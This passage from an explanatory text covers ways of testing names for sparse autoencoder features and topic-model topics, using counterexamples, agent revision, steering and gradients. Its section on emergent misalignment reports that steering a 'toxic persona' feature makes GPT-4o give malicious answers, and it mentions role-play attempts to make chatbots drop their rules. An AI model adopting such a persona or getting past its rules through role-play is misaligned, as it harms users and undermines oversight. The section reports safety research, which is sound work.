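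One of the features was active on a passage that works out 63 × 400 by multiplying first by 4 and then by 100. Gemini suggested that the feature detects language about handling things separately and in sequence. Gemini then wrote a passage about wrapping plates "separately" and cushioning cups "individually", which also activated the feature strongly. Few people would call packing china reasoning, so the example is convincing evidence that the feature responds to this kind of language rather than to reasoning.

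The paraphrase for the same feature is much weaker evidence. It mentions that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications simpler, but it doesn't multiply anything, so a feature that really detected reasoning might well be inactive on it. A paraphrase for another feature is better evidence. The original works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven, with phrases such as "I need to". The paraphrase keeps the numbers and the subtraction but drops the first-person narration, and the feature was inactive on it.

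Some of the passages supposed to contain no reasoning are also debatable. One explains what hikers must do first to cross a mountain pass safely. Working out the steps towards a goal is a kind of reasoning, even if the passage only reports the result.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are strict. A feature must be active on reasoning, stay inactive on phrases that are merely typical of reasoning, and remain active when the vocabulary and style of the reasoning change. Gemini also gets up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample over ten rounds, so even a fairly reliable feature could fail. But for three-quarters of the 153 features with a reported search length, the search took no more than two rounds.

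The researchers do not report running this test on features with well-established names, such as the "Arabic script" feature, so it is unclear whether any feature can pass it. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then gave the verdict. The results are strong evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a name for most of these features, but weaker evidence that no SAE feature detects reasoning. Ma and colleagues add that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features.

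### Revising a name from its counterexamples

A counterexample often suggests a better name. For example, the passage about packing china might lead us to change "reasoning" to "dealing with things one at a time". Several research groups have built AI agents that repeatedly test and revise names in this way.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 write four possible explanations of a feature from its ten most strongly activating passages. For each explanation, GPT-5 wrote a sentence that should activate the feature and was given the measured activation. It then accepted, rejected or revised the explanation, or tried another sentence. The researchers compared the final explanations with ones GPT-5 had written in a single step using Neuronpedia's method, for ten features from each of 12 layers in three language models.

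Revision helped most when someone used the explanation to write new text. On average over the 12 layers, the proportion of new sentences that activated the feature to at least half of its original maximum rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on unseen examples rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Many of the first explanations may have been too broad, which would explain this difference. For example, "English negative contractions" correctly describes passages that already activate a feature for "can't", but it does badly when someone uses it to write a sentence with "won't".

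That example is real. The single-step explanation of one feature was negative contractions with "n't", but the agent found no activation on "won't" or "don't" and narrowed it to "can't". The agent also narrowed another explanation, about land-based habitats and animals, to the word "terrestrial". In both cases, a list of top tokens might have suggested the narrower name immediately. A third feature was active on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, but inactive on a sentence about locking a door, so a list headed by "lock" would have been misleading.

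Neuronpedia had described the Dart feature as web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* produced a new explanation that named Dart and some of its typical code. Texts written from this explanation activated the feature more strongly than any passage Neuronpedia had recorded for it.

However, a name that is too narrow can still do well on this kind of test. If a feature named "can't" were active on all negative contractions, every sentence written to fit the name would still activate it. Near misses can expose this mistake, because a sentence with "won't" would activate the feature without fitting the name. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose negative examples that were similar to activating sentences and found that this revealed biases in existing methods.

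Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, included near misses in the score that guides their agent. The score combines the proportion of texts written to fit the name that activate the feature with the proportion of near misses that don't. It uses the same formula as Wang and colleagues' score for frozen explanations, so a name with proportions of 1.0 and 0.5 scores 0.67.

On 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, up to ten rounds of revision raised this score from 82.1% to 91.4% when the agent started from Neuronpedia's examples. The agent can also start without a corpus, by inserting each token in the vocabulary into a very short text and measuring the feature's activation, which produces another kind of top-token list. Names based on this list began at 72.7% and reached 88.5% after revision, so starting from the poorer list lowered the final score by only 2.9 points.

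Some of these gains may come from fitting the names to the test. The agent receives its score after each round and keeps its best attempt, and the same language model writes the names and the test passages. Liu and colleagues report that SAGE's explanations scored 78.3% on their measure, lower than their own agent's names before any revision, so revision alone can't explain the advantage over SAGE.

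*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests each explanation on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, then ranks the explanations on seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original explanation was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four revisions, a revised explanation would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good, so these percentages alone are not evidence that revision helped.

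The individual cases are more persuasive. The original explanation of one feature described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting, but missed that the feature responds to informal French. All four revised explanations mentioned French and ranked above the original. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research were still nearly tied after revision. The agent reported that the feature had no single meaning, which is more useful than a vague name that covers both.

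A revised name needs a new test on fresh passages, which adds to the already large amount of computation. Liu and colleagues' agent used about 760,000 tokens per feature, including the tokens for describing the feature's effects on the output. At that rate, revising the names of all 16,384 features in one SAE would take about 12 billion tokens, so it makes more sense to revise only the names that someone plans to rely on.

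## Testing a name by changing the component

Editing a text shows how a component responds to its input. Researchers can also keep the text the same, change the component and observe how the model's output changes. If strengthening a feature named "bribery" makes a model write about bribes, this supports the name as a description of the feature's effect on the output. It doesn't show that the feature detects bribery, because the feature could still be inactive on most accounts of it.

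### Steering and ablation

To steer a model, a researcher runs it on a prompt as far as the layer that the SAE describes, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal state, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. If h is the internal state at one token, d is the feature's direction and α is the chosen strength, the steered state is

h + αd

Ablation removes the feature's own contribution. If the feature has strength f at that token, the new state is

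h − fd

Suppose the internal state h has only two numbers, (4, 1), the feature's direction d is (0.6, 0.8), and its strength f is 2. Ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (2.8, −0.6). Steering with a strength of 5 adds (3, 4) and gives (7, 5). Everything else in h stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In a common variant of ablation, the researcher sets f to the feature's average strength instead of zero.

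Ablation shows whether the model was using the feature on a particular prompt, and it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Steering shows what the model would do if the feature were stronger, often much stronger than any real text would make it. Too much steering makes the model write nonsense, so researchers have to check that the output is still coherent. They also need to steer with unrelated features for comparison, because a strong push in almost any direction may change what the model writes.

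In steering, the researcher sets the feature's strength by hand, bypassing whatever normally activates it. Steering can therefore support a name that describes the feature's output, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, which matched descriptions to steered text, but it is at most indirect evidence of what the feature detects.

### Features that mark inputs and features that drive outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two roles coincide. They gave each feature two scores based on its top 20 projected tokens. The input score is the proportion of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), strongly amplified the feature and found which of the 20 tokens then ranked highest in the model's predictions. The score is roughly the increase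 in that token's probability, with a small penalty if its rank is low.

The table shows two of their examples.

| | "Primary" feature (layer 8) | "Hair" feature (layer 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Top projected tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Effect of steering | None at moderate strength, then "school school school" | Coherent text about a girl's hair |

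The first feature is active on the word "primary", and its projected tokens are consistent with this. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who expected the steered text to repeat "primary" would have rejected a name that correctly describes what the feature detects.

The second feature makes the model write about hair, but none of its top activating tokens is on the list of hair words. It may activate just before such words, for example on "her" or "long". The input score would not show this because it counts only the token at each peak. "Hair" is a good name for the feature's effect, but as a name for what the feature detects, it would lead people to expect activation on the word itself.

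Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, choosing 100 at random from each layer. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both, and even some of those produced unexpected text. For example, amplifying a feature whose top activating and projected tokens were mostly forms of "contact" made the model write about lenses.

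Choosing features by their output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of concepts and features. A language model grades the steered text on its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows instructions. The table gives the average combined grade for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
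|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues repeated the test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, based on comparing their selected features with the grades in the first row, but in their own repetition of the test, selection raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Each feature belongs to one concept, so removing a feature also appears to remove its concept from the average, while the grade for prompting covers all the concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping difficult concepts. Still, many features with sensible names from their activating examples are clearly poor at producing the named concept.

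### Why activations do not determine the effect

We cannot, in general, predict a feature's effect just by recording when it is active and what the model then writes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

Suppose features A and B always have the same strength on natural text, and the model's output rises in step with both. The later layers might be using only A, only B, or the average of the two. All three cases would produce the same activations and outputs on natural text, so no correlation, ranking or list of top activating tokens can tell them apart. Ablating A would distinguish them. If both strengths are 3, and the output equals whatever the later layers use, the output would fall to 0 in the first case, stay at 3 in the second, and fall to 1.5 in the third.

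Natural prompts show the output only for the internal states those prompts produce. An intervention usually creates a state they don't produce, and many different models could give the same output for every natural state but different outputs for this one.

What settles the matter is information about the later layers themselves. For small changes, the effect of an intervention is approximately

effect ≈ average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

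Here H is the model's internal state, F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes. The gradient ∇F(H) gives, for each number in H, how fast the output changes as that number changes. Multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in Δ(H) and adding the products gives the predicted effect on one prompt. If the model's weights are available, one backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the gradient for a prompt.

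Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only activations and outputs had selected 39 features as important for questions of this kind. Ablating its top-ranked feature was a large edit to the internal state but changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature, an edit a quarter as large, raised the probability to 0.403. The gradients predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, using a rule that required a result in favour of gradients, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

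Their main experiments covered four language models and 11 kinds of task, including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic. They ablated features one at a time and compared the real effects with two predictions, one from gradients and one from a linear probe (here, a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token of the prompt). In cases where ablation had any effect, the gradients predicted the correct sign 91% to 97% of the time, and the probes 17% to 35%.

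The probes' figures are worse than guessing mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. A probe makes this prediction when the feature is active only earlier in the prompt, which is often the case. The correlations between predicted and real effects are a fairer comparison. They averaged between 0.57 and 0.97 for gradients, depending on the model, and between −0.05 and 0.42 for probes.

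Gradients also become unreliable as the intervention gets stronger. Guo and colleagues checked which methods correctly identified the feature with the largest steering effect in 28 combinations of model and task. Gradients identified it in all 28 when the steps were small, in 16 when the step matched the feature's highest natural activation, and in only 5 at five times that strength. Random choice would be right in about 3. Striking demonstrations of steering often use high strengths, so a feature's effect has to be tested by steering at the strength in question and reading the result.

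### The "toxic persona" feature

Training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features, and a feature's name became part of their explanation.

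The researchers first ran the model on 44 questions before and after the harmful training, and took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. Steering in the opposite direction with these ten reduced malicious answers in the models that had received the harmful training. The researchers named the ten features only after these tests, based mainly on the passages that activated them most.

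They named the most effective one "toxic persona". Its top projected tokens include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", along with "allot" and "freeing", so a person with only that list would probably have named it "violence". In ordinary documents, the passages with the highest activation were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat records, many were attempts to make a chatbot drop its rules by playing a character. The tokens where activation peaked often had no obvious connection with toxicity, so a list of them would not have suggested the name either.

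The name and the claims around it rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Strengthening the feature makes GPT-4o give malicious answers | Steering |
| The feature is active on toxic speech and on requests to play a character without rules | Passages with the highest activation |
| A rise in the feature is a warning that training has made a model misaligned | Activations before and after training |
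| The feature represents a character with consistent traits | An interpretation of the passages and the steered text |

Steering supports "toxic" as a description of the feature's effect. It gives some support to "persona", since the steered answers read like those of a comically evil character, although a feature for a villainous tone might produce much the same text. "Misalignment" would have been too broad a name, because steering with this feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

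Steering is no evidence that the feature works as a warning signal, because that depends on detection. Wang and colleagues measured activation directly. The change in the feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from the rest across the kinds of training data they compared. Activation also rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any malicious answers in the standard test. But some models trained on human-written text gave slightly incoherent answers that the grader counted as misaligned, and the feature was not very active in those models. The researchers think this is a different effect. If so, the feature signals one route to misalignment and would miss others.

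The other nine features show that a feature's effect may be hard to predict from its name. They include "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", neither of which sounds like a likely cause of malicious advice. Many of the ten features also have related directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also moves the state 3 units along the other, so part of the effect of steering with one feature may come from related features.

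If researchers select a feature for its effect and name it afterwards, they can't tell whether the name would have predicted that effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, came closer to testing such a prediction with four open models. From the features whose activation had changed most after harmful training, they chose 126 whose written explanations, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, suggested a connection to misalignment. Steering with 25 of them (20%) made a well-behaved model give misaligned but coherent answers.

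On three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same pool. For each feature, they took the highest rate of misaligned answers reached with no more than 10% of answers incoherent, as before. The table gives the average of these rates.

| Model | Chosen by explanation | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

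The explanations were clearly informative, although trying extra strengths for promising features gave the chosen group a small advantage. Yet four out of five features with a suitable explanation did not produce the behaviour. As Guo and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect, the change in a feature's activation during training did not predict its steering effect either. The most effective feature, from Gemma 3 27B and labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

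Vetter and colleagues also found that a feature can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. The features of Qwen and Gemma 2 that were best at producing misaligned answers did not reliably suppress them when the researchers steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction. The misalignment in those models may have relied on other features. A safety team that planned to stop misalignment by suppressing one well-named feature would need to test whether suppressing it works.

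### Interventions as a source of better names

An intervention can also suggest a name, which researchers can then test by predicting activations. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) did this for SAE features of image models in *From Activation to Intervention*. Researchers usually name these features from the images that activate them most, but those images may share several properties. In one case, the top images suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but they also fit a feature for the tail's position or for birds in flight.

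Gu and colleagues took a network's internal state for each patch of an image, increased or reduced one feature's contribution, and used a second network to turn the result back into a picture. Strengthening the tail feature made the tail whiter but did not change the bird's position, which suggests a more specific name than "tail".

To score the explanations, they used 1,000 features for each combination of image model and dataset. For each feature, they found five pairs of new images that were very similar overall but activated the feature very differently. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra received an explanation and had to pick the image in each pair that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. This tests detection, and the less active image is a hard negative because it is so similar to the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one image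 model, DINOv3.

| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | General images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most active and altered images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When the evaluator already had the most and least active images, adding the altered ones raised the score in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and image model, usually by one or two points. The least active images, which require no intervention, helped more. For birds, adding them to the most active images raised the score by 6.7 points.

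The benefit is less certain for names, which consist of words. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues had the language model write descriptions from each set of images and then used only the descriptions. Adding altered images to the images that activated the feature most raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.7%. When the model also had the images that activated it least, accuracy was 67.3% without the altered images and 67.1% with them. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about three points, so neither difference is convincing.

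When the researchers ran the altered pictures through the image model again, the feature's activation had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time. A picture meant to show more of a feature may therefore show something else, so anyone who names the feature from it should first measure the feature's activation on it.

### Steering a topic

We can't test the name of an ordinary LDA topic by steering it. A language model's later layers use its features to calculate an output, but LDA has no later calculation that uses a topic. If we raise a topic's share by hand, the model's formula gives the topic's words a higher probability, but this follows from the definition of a topic, so it isn't evidence for the name.

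Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, replaced words with SAE features to build topics that can be steered. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B and count the tokens at which each feature's activation is above the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations. They fit a topic model to these counts. In the version based on LDA, each topic is a probability distribution over features, and a language model names the topic by summarising the descriptions of its top features in one sentence. Errors in those descriptions can carry over into the name.

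Because every feature has a direction inside the language model, a topic has one too:

s = (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …) / ‖β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …‖

where β₁ is the first feature's weight in the topic, d₁ is its direction, and dividing by the length of the sum gives s a length of 1. To steer, the researchers remove whatever part of the internal state already lies along s and add λs in its place. Setting λ to zero ablates the topic.

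One topic from Wikipedia articles had a summary about college and professional sport. Given the prompt "A text about" and a λ of 10, the model wrote about the history of a place and its people. At 20 it wrote about the coronavirus, at 30 about the NBA (the US professional basketball league) draft, and at 50 about a college basketball player.

Zheng and colleagues tested the LDA version on eight collections, including bills in Congress and poems. For each topic, they generated equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts, and a language model picked the one that best represented the topic's summary. It picked a steered text 84% of the time for short Reddit comments, the lowest rate, and 99% for bills, the highest. Random guessing would give 50%.

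This tests the name only as a description of output, and the comparison is easy. An unsteered continuation of "A text about" could be about anything, so the summary "sport" would probably succeed as often as one about college basketball. Comparing texts steered towards similar topics would show whether the details of a summary are right.

In a second test, the researchers compared the probabilities that the steered model assigned to documents with a high share of the topic and to documents from other topics. Steering towards the topic made its own documents relatively more probable, and ablation made them relatively less probable. This is good evidence that the direction corresponds to the topic's documents, but the test doesn't use the topic's name, so the result would be the same if the name were wrong.

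The researchers repeated this test with directions built from only the top one, five or ten features of each topic. The direction built from all the features worked best, so the features left out of a short list also contribute to what the topic does. Similarly, the whaling grounds outside Schmidt's ten positions were a large part of his shipping topic.

Strong steering made the text less natural. Zheng and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns lower probability to the text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

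| Steering strength (λ) | Perplexity across the eight collections |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2–6.3 |
| 20 | 6.6–7.2 |
| 30 | 7.5–8.9 |
| 40 | 8.6–11.6 |
| 50 | 11.0–20.1 |

The paper describes the perplexities as close to those of unsteered text. This is fair at a strength of 20 but not at 50, and strengths of 30 or more produced 80% of the wins in the first test. Some increase in perplexity is unavoidable, because the unsteered model assigns a low probability to basketball after "A text about".

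### Topics as causes

Social scientists often want to know how a component of a text affects people rather than a model, such as whether voters prefer candidates whose biographies mention military service. The political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer developed methods for this in 2016 and 2018. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021) summarises their 2016 work as extracting possible causes, or treatments, from a collection of texts and estimating their effects on human decisions.

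In an experiment of this kind, researchers give each participant a randomly chosen text and record a response, such as a rating of the candidate it describes. They identify which of a short list of components each text contains, then compare the responses to texts with and without each component. The components are called latent treatments because the researchers infer them from the texts rather than setting them directly.

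Random assignment makes the people who read about soldiers similar, on average, to the people who read about teachers, but the biographies may still differ in other ways. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers want the effect of one component of a text but can usually randomise only whole texts.

Suppose that mentioning military service raises a candidate's rating by 2 points and patriotic language raises it by 5. Patriotic language appears in 80% of the biographies that mention military service and 20% of the others. The difference in average ratings between the two groups is then

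2 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 5

If the researchers have a component for military service but none for patriotic language, they will report an effect of 5 points for military service, even though 3 of those points come from patriotic language. If patriotic language were equally common in both groups, they would report the correct effect of 2 points.

Fong and Grimmer's method rules out the first situation by assuming what they call sufficiency, which means that two texts with the same components produce the same response on average, even if individual readers react differently. They show that this is equivalent to assuming that anything else in the text that affects the response is uncorrelated with the components. This is hard to satisfy for components such as topics, which exist because words and subjects tend to occur together. Adding a component for patriotic language would solve the problem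 in this example, but researchers can do that only if they know, or discover through their method, that such language matters.

A more direct solution is to write two versions of a candidate's biography that differ only in a sentence about military service, and randomly assign each reader one of them. Readers may still infer from that sentence that the candidate is disciplined or conservative, so any name for the cause is still an interpretation of what they responded to.

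According to *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a reader perceives both the treatment and other attributes of the same words, and both affect the response. The paper explicitly assumes that the researchers' label for the treatment matches what readers perceive, and treats this as natural when specific words define the treatment. The assumption is much less safe for a topic named after its top words. If researchers had used the Associated Press topic called "Education" as a treatment, some of the articles with a high share of it might have been about Haiti, and the measured effect of "education" would then include readers' reactions to a political crisis.
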